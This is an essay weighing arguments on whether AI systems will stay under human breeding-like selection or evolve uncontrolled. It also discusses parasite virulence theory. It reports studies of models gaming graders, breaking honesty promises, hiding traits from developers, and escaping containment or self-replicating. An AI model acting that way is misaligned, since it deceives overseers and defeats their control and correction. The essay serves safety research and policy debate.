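Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems seek dominance and resist attempts to switch them off if the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. Such systems would be a grave danger to human societies. The competition might begin by mistake, or someone might set it up deliberately. Boudry and Friederich borrow an example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory, and the winners use it to make more of their kind.

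They don't assume that blind selection would begin if human control ended. Intelligent systems might plan their own successors, and would have little reason to rely on trial and error. This makes animal-like selfishness less likely, but the systems might still plan a future with no place for people. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, though he also notes that parasites almost never kill off their host populations.

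### Breeding for the grader

As long as people keep control, the domestication argument relies on them to select the traits they want. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to remove systems that show signs of deceit or a hunger for dominance, which would put such systems at a reproductive disadvantage. But Darwin observed that a breeder "can act only on external and visible characters". Boudry accepts that this will probably be true of AI too, but replies that it was true of dog breeding until recently. The comparison is weaker if AI systems can work out what their developers are testing for, which dogs never did.

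Boudry and Friederich consider the possibility that a selfish AI with situational awareness might hide its selfishness to avoid being selected against. They find this close to circular, because the system would already need to be selfish to have a motive for hiding it. For the process to count as Darwinian, selfishness would also have to increase a little with each generation without developers ever noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect that.

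Misleading behaviour can also develop in a model that isn't selfish at the start. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. People can't read all the attempts, so an automated grader often scores them. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

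Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model "believes" about its grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one trivial style of Python code, such as single rather than double quotation marks, and users preferred the opposite; in the other's, these preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party liked, so the model couldn't just imitate an AI it had read about. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers checked whose preference it followed. They also tested cases where the grader's preference conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional European law.

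The method needs the parties' preferences to conflict. In an early version, the documents gave only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership would read that European law favoured a certain style and conclude that the leadership must favour it too. With two opposed parties, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

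Højmark and colleagues then tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, on average across 14 coding evaluations. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties.

In a separate test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 24% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The odds of a broken promise were therefore about twice as high under the first description as under the second for the early version, and about 68 times as high for the late one. Before it saw any documents, the late version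 already broke its promise at a rate close to 87%.

This partly supports the domestication view. Training had made o3 more responsive to whatever was selecting it, and a late version that had learned that the grader rewarded honesty kept its promise nine times out of ten. But the grader was software standing in for the developers, and when its criteria differed from what the developers wanted, the model often followed the grader in these tests, which amounts to selection for the appearance of helpfulness. The results still fall short of confirming Hendrycks's prediction, because Højmark and colleagues did not test whether o3 tried to preserve or spread itself.

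The result may not apply to AI in general. The o3 versions lacked the safety training that developers normally add before release, and the researchers tested them only in coding environments. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). However, Højmark and colleagues found that a copy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, against 33 for the unmodified model.

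### Traits that nobody chose

Training can spread a trait that the grader never rewards, as long as the trait tends to accompany something the grader does reward. Biologists describe this with the Price equation. In its simplest form, where offspring inherit a trait unchanged, the change in the trait's average value from one generation to the next equals the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts take the place of individuals and the reward takes the place of fitness.

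Suppose that half of a model's answers sound confident, that confident answers are right 60% of the time and hesitant ones 40%, and that the grader rewards only right answers. Average reward is 0.5 and the covariance between confidence and reward is 0.05, so the share of confident answers rises by 0.05/0.5, from 50% to 60%, and reaches 69% after another round. Confidence increases even though nobody asked for it, and the increase does not make any particular answer more accurate.

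*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a simulation of this effect with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Rewards depended on the hidden quality of an action. The simulation also included a trait that was correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The simulation is too simple to show which traits accompany success in a real language model, but it does show that developers can change a trait without choosing to.

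Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can find the cause of a bad trait. The paper tests the framework on several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

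Suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts, spread evenly over ten kinds of task. It can practice a trick that works on only one kind in 1,000 of those attempts. If the same attempts cover 1,000 kinds of task, it can practice the trick in only ten. Working out what the grader checks is useful for every task, so the model can practice that in all 10,000 attempts either way. *Physics of RL*, a separate toy model, leads to a similar hypothesis, that reward-seeking can be very rare at the start and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

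If the prediction is right, a wide range of tests also favours a model that has learned to satisfy testers. This complicates one of Boudry and Friederich's replies. They expected AI's many uses to bring many kinds of tests and safety requirements, and saw no reason why so many pressures would favour selfishness. A model that has learned to satisfy testers is not necessarily selfish, and the framework does not establish that any released model seeks reward. But people could control every step of reproduction and still favour a strategy they would reject if they could see it.

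Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* goes further, arguing that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take seriously the possibility of AIs that pursue other things close to reward, including whatever gets them selected. Such an AI would be much closer to what Hendrycks fears, but the post doesn't claim that one has been observed.

### Selecting against bad behaviour

There is also direct evidence that developers can breed for good conduct. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into an ordinary reinforcement learning run at OpenAI. The resulting model outperformed a comparison model with the same starting point and amount of computing on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception, cheating and harmful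 advice. When the researchers limited the training on these traits to conversations about health, behaviour still improved in unrelated areas.

The improvement was also fairly durable. Prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona had less effect on it, and further training on bad medical advice did less damage to its behaviour outside medicine. The researchers caution that ordinary reinforcement learning may explain some of that resistance. Boudry and Friederich would predict these results, which are probably the best evidence for their view. The benchmarks can't fully settle the matter, though, because a model that had learned to please graders could also score well on them. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that sided with users in a test of reward-seeking and explained that graders would reward this choice.

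Boudry is confident that laboratories can weed out bad behaviour, but their success also depends on what they do after detecting it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that if developers simply penalise the cheating a monitor catches, they may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

A model may also take the selection process into account. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely after further training. In their examples, the goals it was protecting appeared to match what its developers intended. A model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to keep them. Boudry and Friederich set this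 possibility aside as nearly circular. It does require bad goals to begin with, as they say, but flawed training could produce them.

Removing the bad examples from a model's training data, much as a breeder culls animals, does not always work either. Developers often train a new model to imitate answers written by an older "teacher" model. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini trained this way: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. They call these traits hereditary and traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher. This is better evidence that models inherit conduct than the labels on Hugging Face. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the teacher's answers left both traits in place, but replacing them with another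 model's answers, the equivalent of changing the parent, removed both.

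## The view that breeding may give way to uncontrolled evolution

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance applies only while people decide which AI systems reproduce. Much of Müller and colleagues' paper on evolvable AI, published in *PNAS* in April 2026, concerns how people could lose that control. They think the danger could arrive well before AI matches human intelligence, a threshold they consider arbitrary. They worry more about the point at which AI can keep evolving greater complexity.

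### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller and colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, which Boudry and Friederich call domestication, people set the standard of success and control which variants reproduce. In the ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment where nobody sets a standard, and the ones that spread best become common.

Breeding is already routine in computer science. Genetic algorithms date from the 1960s, and developers now use similar methods to improve prompts, whole models and the rules by which models learn. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, an account of the paper in The Brighter Side of News, mentions AutoML-Zero, a project that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning by evolving short programs built from basic mathematical operations.

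Müller and colleagues consider the ecosystem scenario more dangerous because selfish replication leads to cheating, parasitism and deception even in very simple systems. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no great intelligence but manipulates mammals vastly more complex than itself. Evolution can also cause harm without any hostility. When cyanobacteria evolved photosynthesis, the oxygen they released made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier microbes.

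The institute also makes the bolder claim that an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert resources people need to survive, because AI and people need some of the same ones. This claim is less secure than the rest of the account because it assumes that nothing else stops the system's growth first. If an AI still needed people to maintain its hardware, depriving them of those resources might destroy the AI too.

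### How a breeder could lose control

Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait helps the organism escape the farmer's control. AI developers select mainly for cognitive ability. Müller and colleagues argue that this is different because people stay in charge of animals by being cleverer than them, and each more capable generation of AI narrows that gap.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that greater ability does not bring a wish to escape. For decades, developers have selected chess programs for strength, and the programs now far outplay any grandmaster without having become harder to control. This is a fair answer to the claim that intelligence alone produces ambition. But a chess program can use its ability only to play chess. As an agent gets better at writing code and managing accounts, it gains the skills it would need to evade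 supervision, so a small flaw in its goals would matter more.

Farmers also bred animals to be docile, and AI developers try to do the same. Müller and colleagues' argument therefore depends on whether developers can select for controllability as effectively as they select for ability. Ability is much easier to measure, because a test can show whether a program runs, while it is harder to find out how a system would behave if its misbehavior would go undetected.

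Their second argument is that imperfect containment will favour the variants that get around it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose that a million unwanted copies of an AI are running and that one in a thousand has some way of hiding. Defenders delete 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. About 10,000 ordinary copies and 500 hidden ones survive, so the hidden share rises from 0.1% to nearly 5%. If the survivors multiply back to a million before each new attempt, the hidden share reaches 71% after the second attempt and 99% after the third. A fourth attempt would remove only about half of the population, whereas the first removed almost all of it.

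A weaker measure would have favoured hiding less. If the defenders had caught only 60% of the ordinary copies each time, three attempts would have raised the share of hidden copies to just 0.2%, though far more copies would have survived. So, as Müller and colleagues say, control that is strong but imperfect favours escape the most.

Their conclusion that control must be perfect does not quite follow, because the example gives the survivors time to multiply between attempts. Without that time, even the hidden copies would halve with every attempt, and ten attempts would reduce a thousand of them to about one. Speed can therefore partly make up for imperfect detection. Still, the record of eradicating living things is discouraging. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of Boudry's essay, points out that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox,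 after centuries of effort.

### Tierra

Much of the evidence about selection without a breeder comes from digital evolution. The classic experiment is Tierra, built by the ecologist Tom Ray. In most earlier simulations, the researcher decided what counted as success and the software copied the winners. Ray wanted programs that copied themselves and had no goal set from outside (*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, 1991).

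Tierra is a computer simulated inside a real one. Ray chose this design partly for safety, since evolving programs that could run on ordinary machines might be very hard to eradicate. He also doubted that ordinary machine code could evolve much, because almost any random change breaks it, so he designed a more forgiving language with only 32 instructions.

Programs in Tierra competed for processor time and for memory, which held 60,000 instructions. A program could run the code in another's block of memory but could not write there. Random errors produced variants, and a routine called the reaper deleted programs to make room for new ones.

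The way programs located code turned out to be important. A jump instruction in most machine languages gives an exact address, but in Tierra it gives a short pattern, such as 0001, and the computer searches in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110. Ray took the idea from molecules, which bind to a matching shape wherever they come into contact with it.

Ray began with a single ancestor program of 80 instructions that did nothing except reproduce. It located its beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory, copied itself there and released the copy as a separate program. Ray (1995) explains that the ancestor measured itself only once and reused the result for every later copy.

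Shorter programs soon appeared and spread, because they took less time to copy. The smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware Messenger.

Some of the short programs were parasites that had lost their copying code. When a parasite tried to jump to the missing code, the search continued into the surrounding memory and found a neighbour's. The parasite then ran the neighbour's code to copy itself. This did the host no direct damage, but the parasite's offspring took up space that the host's offspring could have used. Parasites could not take over completely, though, because the more common they became, the more of them failed to find a host.

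Resistant hosts evolved next. According to Ray's explanation for Ars Electronica, these hosts no longer kept a record of their own size and location, so they had to remeasure themselves before every copy. This used extra processor time, but a parasite that ran their code lost its own record and could not copy itself. The resistant hosts often multiplied and devastated the parasites. In some runs, parasites then overcame this defence by evolving to remeasure themselves too.

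Other hosts evolved into hyper-parasites, or parasites of parasites. They let a parasite run their code, then used its processor time to copy themselves. In communities where hyper-parasites dominated, some programs evolved to reproduce only in cooperating groups, which cheats later invaded.

The programs in Tierra evolved parasitism, immunity and cooperation, though nobody had written these into the system, and Ray was surprised by how much emerged. Selection favoured only copying, so a program that used its neighbour's work did as well as one that did the work itself, or better. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that other simulated ecosystems have produced similar relationships.

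A recent Google experiment, described in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026), began with more than half a million random 32-byte programs and no self-copying ancestor. A program that solved a mathematical problem got more chances to interact with others, but it could spread only by copying itself. Self-copying programs still arose from the random code. The first successful kind used its entire length for copying and had no room left for mathematics, so the number of problems solved fell as it spread. More compact programs that could both copy themselves and solve problems later replaced it.

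Cicala and colleagues then removed the instruction that the compact copiers relied on, along with its close relatives. Another way of copying evolved, though it took over much more slowly. This modestly supports Müller and colleagues' point about containment, since the obstacle delayed the process but did not end it. The delay could be very long, and when the programs had no mathematical problems to solve, the change was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

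We can't tell from experiments like these how soon AI might evolve in this way, or how people would fare if it did. Ray gave his programs a working ancestor, free processor time and a language in which programs often still worked after mutation. The programs never had to find a new computer, pay for electricity or please a customer, and there were no people in Tierra to exploit or to fight back. Ordinary code breaks easily when it is changed, but this is less of an obstacle for modern AI, because a model usually still works after someone rewords its instructions or fine-tunes it. However, it is much harder to find a computer that can run a large model than one that can run a program of 80 instructions.

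### Why AI could evolve faster than organisms

Organisms depend mostly on random mutation, but AI systems can also pass on what they learn. In Lo and Zhao's model, this speeds up adaptation if the learning works well enough.

AI lineages can also exchange parts. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller and colleagues compare adapters and model merges to bacteria picking up resistance genes from other species. Suppose two useful changes each appear in one new variant in a thousand. Only one variant in a million would have both by chance. But if one lineage has found the first change and another the second, a developer or an agent can combine them.

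Changes to AI systems need not be random. A language model can search for useful public code and work out what it would do before trying it. Müller and colleagues liken this to cancer, which takes over developmental programmes that the body already has. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) adds that such systems could evolve the ability to evolve, for instance by learning when to make random changes and when to design them.

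These are good reasons to expect fast change, but people can use the same methods. A laboratory can design a fix and send it to every copy of a model without waiting for anything to breed. Foresight also makes the process less like evolution in the wild, so the comparison with selfish animals becomes less reliable as the speed increases. The argument is strongest if people have already lost control, because they would have much less time to recover than they have with resistant bacteria.

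### A new major transition

Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could be a "major transition", a concept that Szathmáry developed with the biologist John Maynard Smith in a 1995 book. In such a transition, entities that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger whole that reproduces as a unit. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) notes that the parts can no longer reproduce on their own. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), there have been seven or eight earlier transitions in almost four billion years.

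According to The Brighter Side of News, the early signs include new forms of heredity, such as merge recipes, and teams of agents that work as one unit. This differs from Rainey and Hochberg's proposal, as described by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, that people and AI would together become the new individual.

Two conditions remain unmet. People still maintain the machines, and developers' decisions about deployment still limit open-ended evolution. Teams of agents also seem to fail the requirement that members can no longer reproduce independently, because anyone can copy one model without the rest of its team. For now, "major transition" describes what might happen and adds little evidence that it will. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry themselves thought the earlier transitions could easily not have happened.

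### Many breeders or none

Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but denies that it is near. He argued this first in his essay and then in a commentary in *PNAS*, to which Müller and colleagues replied in July 2026.

Much of the dispute is about who selects. Müller and colleagues criticised Boudry and Friederich for assuming central control, and think selection looks more like ecology than farming. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter them, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A firm may breed its model to be docile, but a platform may then favour versions that keep people scrolling, and criminals may favour versions that are good at attacks.

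Boudry answers that selection by many separate breeders is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties and dog breeds with no central plan and often without realising it. An AI bred to be addictive would do harm, as cigarettes do, but the harm would come from its breeders' aims. He also argues that breeders who want different things will pull AI in different directions, making a single selfish type less likely to emerge.

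Boudry is right that this is domestication, if domestication means that people decide which variants reproduce. The argument from variety is weaker, because breeders with different aims can still favour the same trait. Nearly all of them want capable systems, and the research on reinforcement learning suggests that many different tests can favour a model that has learned to satisfy testers. Having many breeders also makes it more likely that one will release a system that can reproduce without a breeder. Boudry himself finds it plausible that somebody eventually will, by accident or on purpose.

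The two sides also interpret the Darwin Gödel Machine differently. This system keeps an archive of coding agents. It selects one, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether the new version works and does anything interesting. Better coding agents are also better at improving code, including their own, so each improvement can help produce the next. Müller and colleagues think techniques like this are moving closer to the ecosystem scenario.

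Boudry notes that an agent's chance of having offspring depends largely on its scores in two tests that people chose, one on fixing software bugs and the other on programming exercises. He compares the system to a corn breeder, an analogy he credits to Claude. He seems to be right about the current system, which generates the variation itself while people still control selection. But a developer could easily give up much of that control by replacing the test scores with money the agents earned online, without changing the rest of the design.

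### Testing what can be seen

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders worked this way for thousands of years, which addresses the worry about relying on outward behaviour better than the worry about missing rare failures.

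Suppose that a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then give the system ten million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day. A breeder who misjudges one puppy has one dangerous dog, whereas every copy of a flawed model has the flaw.

The disagreement about deception is partly about words. Boudry thinks that language models produce deceptive text because they continue the stories they are given, just as they produce declarations of love when continuing a romance. He adds that deception would evolve only if deceptive systems outcompeted honest ones over many generations, and that laboratories currently select against deception by retraining models that deceive. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether the deception evolved or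 came from training, and that the system could use this leverage to gain the ability to reproduce. The origin of the deception matters less here than Boudry suggests, because a person who acts on a convincing falsehood is misled either way.

### The "Wuhan moment" and precaution

In their original paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals over a very long time, while AI has been domesticated from the beginning. Müller and colleagues say that he misread the comparison. They meant that scientists already knew the routes animal diseases take to reach people, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them.

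Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped every route, and recalls that many epidemiologists expected the next pandemic to be influenza. He thinks it will be equally hard to predict which AIs might cause trouble if they began to replicate in the wild. He is probably right, but this supports his opponents' case as much as his own, because if nobody can list the routes in advance, a general limit on self-replication looks more sensible than a separate rule for each route.

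The trio also appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They extend the principle considerably, arguing that because some experts think society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

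Boudry replies that caution can also lead to deaths. Opposition to nuclear power caused more deaths from burning fossil fuels, and several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots although COVID caused far more clots. But he grants that a special rule for catastrophic and irreversible risks may be reasonable, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

The practical disagreement is therefore smaller than it appears from the exchange. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would deprive society of little, since few people have a legitimate use for an AI that nobody can recall. But Müller and colleagues also want all AI reproduction to stay under centralised human control, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says must be "absolute and complete". Taken literally, this requirement would end the open sharing of model weights, and the worst-case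 rule offers no way to decide whether the protection is worth that loss.

### The comparison with computer viruses

Boudry expects that self-replicating AI would be very hard to eradicate if it got loose, but he does not expect it to end the world. He compares it most closely to computer viruses, which hackers have released for decades. Some viruses even alter their own code to avoid detection. Defenders have always adapted before a virus infected every computer, though neither side has won for good. He thinks domesticated AIs would likewise hunt down the feral ones.

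The comparison is limited because, as Ray pointed out in 1991, computer viruses and worms copy themselves but do not evolve. A virus that changes its own code to look different is following a method that its programmer wrote. So the decades without catastrophe are mostly evidence about replicators that improve only when a person improves them. The record still has some value, since defenders have kept up with the improvements that skilled programmers supplied. But it provides little evidence about a replicator that could find new weaknesses by itself and pass them on to its copies.

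Boudry thinks extinction would require an AI that improved itself too fast for anyone to respond. He finds this implausible because predators and parasites rarely wipe out their prey or hosts. He admits that humans are a large exception, since we drove several species of large animals to extinction because we were much more intelligent and had better technology. He replies that feral AIs would face domesticated AIs as well as people. This reply is reasonable if the defenders have better systems and more computing power, which is likely at first but not guaranteed.

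A reader of the essay also supported Boudry by pointing out that feral dogs differ from wolves because they descend from animals that people bred, and that they still wag their tails. An AI that escaped would also begin with the traits its developers had selected. How long it kept them would depend on whether obedience hindered copying and on how many generations passed, and AI generations could be short.

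### Whether any AI lineage has escaped

In tests, some AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions. Müller and colleagues cite this as a sign that the danger is close, but add that the ability is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

As of July 2026, no AI lineage is known to have persisted outside human control. Boudry wrote that none of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents reproduced autonomously in the wild and that AI had been totally domesticated for its entire history. Müller and colleagues gave no counterexample in their reply, although one would have helped their case.

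A commenter on Boudry's later essay objects that agents running on OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. An intrusion like that is serious and weakens any assumption that containment will hold, but it does not make the agents a lineage. To form one, copies of them would have to keep running without their operators, make further copies, and pass on changes that affected how well those copies spread.

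### Thresholds for evolvability

If breeding could give way to uncontrolled evolution gradually, regulators need a way to notice the change. In July 2026, Rana and Singh proposed that auditors assess the whole agent system, because examining the model alone may not show whether the system can evolve. They also argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings will be hard to enforce until someone defines measurable thresholds for it.

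Auditors would check for the five properties in Rana and Singh's lineage test: new instances, inheritance, variation, selection and access to the outside world. Selection could come from a benchmark, the market or the need to avoid detection. Rana and Singh's example is Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run and can also update the underlying model.

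They would also require developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, adapters and merged models, much as a breeder keeps a pedigree. No system could acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Developers would have to sign each variant so they could revoke it, and run shutdown tests they had specified in advance.

These rules are more practical than a demand for absolute control. The records would be useful even if AI never evolved by itself, because investigators could trace a fault from one model to all its descendants. But the five properties do not distinguish breeding from uncontrolled evolution as clearly as the proposal requires. The Darwin Gödel Machine produces new agents, keeps their code, varies it and selects among the results, so it has at least four of the five properties, even though people set the tests. An auditor would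 also have to find out who can change the selection criteria and who can stop the copying.

The thresholds do not yet have numerical values either. One possible measure is the average number of further copies each copy makes without a person's approval. If this stays below one, an escaped lineage will dwindle unless a new variant makes more copies. If it rises above one, the lineage can grow, and a record of its ancestry will not be enough to stop it.

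## How biologists explain the harm a parasite does

An AI lineage that spread without human control could benefit or harm people. Boudry takes some comfort from the fact that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. For much of the twentieth century, biologists commonly made the stronger claim that parasites evolve to become harmless. In the 1980s they replaced this view with a theory that the harm depends on how the parasite spreads, and any comparison between AI and parasites has to start from that theory.

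### The harmlessness hypothesis

Biologists usually credit the pathologist Theobald Smith with the hypothesis that parasites evolve to become harmless, although *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases* notes that his theory was more complex than the usual summary. According to the hypothesis, a parasite gains nothing by killing its host, because a dead host stops spreading the infection. A milder strain keeps its host alive longer, infects more new hosts and eventually replaces the harsher strain. If this continues, virulence falls to zero. Serious disease is therefore a sign that a parasite has only recently begun infecting that host. Levin's *The Evolution and Maintenance of Virulence in Microparasites* describes this as the traditional view.

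In *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?*, Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023) express the argument in terms of R0, the number of new infections that one infected host causes in a population with no prior infection. R0 depends on how fast a host infects others and how long its infection lasts. A mutation that makes the parasite less deadly and changes nothing else lengthens the infection and so raises R0. This conclusion is correct only if harm and transmission are independent. Robert May and Roy Anderson made this point in 1983, as Kerr, Liu and colleagues (2015) recount in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*.

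The harm a parasite does is usually linked to how well it spreads. A parasite has to multiply inside one host before it can infect the next, and multiplying tends to damage the host. A strain that did no damage might multiply so little that it rarely spread. Smallpox also became more virulent over the centuries, which counts against the hypothesis that parasites evolve to become harmless. Some infections are harmless, such as the relative of HIV that sooty mangabeys, an African monkey, carry without symptoms. But Kun and colleagues point out that the monkeys may have evolved to tolerate the virus, in which case its harmlessness is mostly due to changes in the monkeys, not in the virus.

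### The trade-off model

Anderson and May proposed the standard alternative in 1982. In its simplest form,

R0 ∝ b(v) / (d + v).

Here *v* is virulence, measured as the extra death rate the parasite causes, and *b*(*v*) is the rate at which an infected host infects others, which rises with virulence. The rate at which infections end for other reasons, such as recovery or an unrelated death, is *d*. Infections last 1/(*d* + *v*) on average, so a more virulent strain has less time to spread.

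The result depends on how quickly the gains in transmission shrink. Suppose *b*(*v*) = *v*/(*k* + *v*), where *k* is the virulence at which transmission reaches half its maximum. R0 is then proportional to *v*/[(*k* + *v*)(*d* + *v*)]. Its slope has the same sign as *kd* − *v*², so R0 rises until *v* equals the square root of *kd* and then falls. With *k* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.04 per day, the virulence that maximizes R0 is 0.1 per day. Raising *d* to 0.16 doubles that virulence to 0.2.

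| Virulence (*v*) | Relative R0 when *d* = 0.04 | Relative R0 when *d* = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.23 | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 2.04 | 1.10 |
| 0.2 | 1.85 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.01 |

When an infection is likely to end soon anyway, killing the host takes away fewer of the parasite's chances to spread. The number of new infections also changes little near the virulence that maximizes it. With *d* at 0.04, a strain with half or double that virulence causes only about 9% fewer new infections, so selection near the maximum is weak.

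The death rate can rise while the share of infected hosts that die falls, as Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015) warn in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*. In the example, the best strain kills 71% of its hosts when *d* is 0.04 and 56% when *d* is 0.16, because more infections end before they can kill. Experimenters often measure the share of hosts that die, while the theory is about the death rate.

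If transmission rises in direct proportion to virulence, there is no intermediate optimum. R0 is then proportional to *v*/(*d* + *v*), which always increases with *v*. Selection drives harm up until something outside the model stops it, such as a limit on how fast the parasite can multiply. If transmission doesn't depend on virulence, R0 is highest when *v* is zero, as the harmlessness hypothesis predicts. The formula can therefore predict no harm, moderate harm or as much harm as possible, and we can't tell which without knowing how the parasite's transmission varies with its virulence.

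The strain with the highest R0 wins only under certain conditions. One, according to *Darwin review*, is that infection with any strain gives immunity to all of them. Another is that the disease has reached a steady level. Early in an epidemic, when susceptible hosts are plentiful, the fastest-growing strain becomes the most common even if it kills its hosts quickly. If *S* is the supply of susceptible hosts, an infection grows at the rate *Sv*/(*k* + *v*) − *d* − *v*, which is highest when *v* = √(*kS*) − *k*. If *d* is 0.04 and *S* is four times its long-run level, the fastest-growing strain has a virulence of 0.45, compared with 0.1 once *S* reaches that level.

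The results of an experiment with a virus that infects bacteria matched this prediction. Cressler and colleagues describe how a virulent strain, which burst its host cells, dominated at first. As infection became common, a milder strain that mostly passed from a cell to its descendants took over. The researchers had used a model to predict both the direction and the size of these changes.

### What shifts the balance

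The simple model allows only one strain per host. When unrelated strains share a host, a strain that exploits the host slowly leaves resources to its rivals, which may kill the host anyway. Most models therefore predict that competition within hosts raises virulence. In rodents infected with several strains of malaria, the strain that destroyed the most red blood cells dominated the infection. If the strains are close relatives, kin selection favours lower virulence, because they all benefit when the host lives longer.

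A parasite that passes from parent to offspring needs its host to reproduce, so harming the host leaves the parasite with fewer descendants. The model therefore predicts that such parasites will evolve to do less harm, and this is among its predictions with the best experimental support. Pagán, Montes and colleagues tested it in *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus* (2014), using three strains of cucumber mosaic virus in thale cress, a small weed. They measured virulence as the share of a plant's seed output lost to infection. After five rounds in which the virus spread only through seeds, virulence fell from 0.75 to 0.58 in one strain and from 0.76 to 0.60 in another. The third strain's fall, from 0.68 to 0.60, was not statistically significant. When the researchers moved the viruses from plant to plant instead, virulence hardly changed. The plants also adapted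 to the virus passed through their seeds, which reduced the harm further.

Parasites that survive longer outside the host should be more harmful, since they depend less on keeping their current host alive. Biologists call this idea the Curse of the Pharaoh, after the death of Lord Carnarvon, who had entered Tutankhamun's tomb. Among 16 pathogens of the human respiratory tract, those that lasted longer outside the body, such as smallpox and tuberculosis, tended to be deadlier. But among 16 viruses of the bacterium *E. coli*, the more virulent ones survived less well outside the host. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* compiled 22 studies of parasites that spread through the environment and found no common pattern.

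Carriers such as mosquitoes can spread a disease from a host too ill to move. The biologist Paul Ewald therefore predicted that insect-borne diseases would be more severe than those spread by contact. Later models showed that this isn't true in general, because severity depends on how transmission changes as the host gets sicker. Cressler and colleagues doubt that any simple rule will hold for insect-borne diseases.

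The harm a parasite does also depends on how widely its hosts mix. When hosts meet only their neighbours, a harsh strain soon runs out of susceptible hosts within reach. Several experiments have found that restricted movement favours milder strains.

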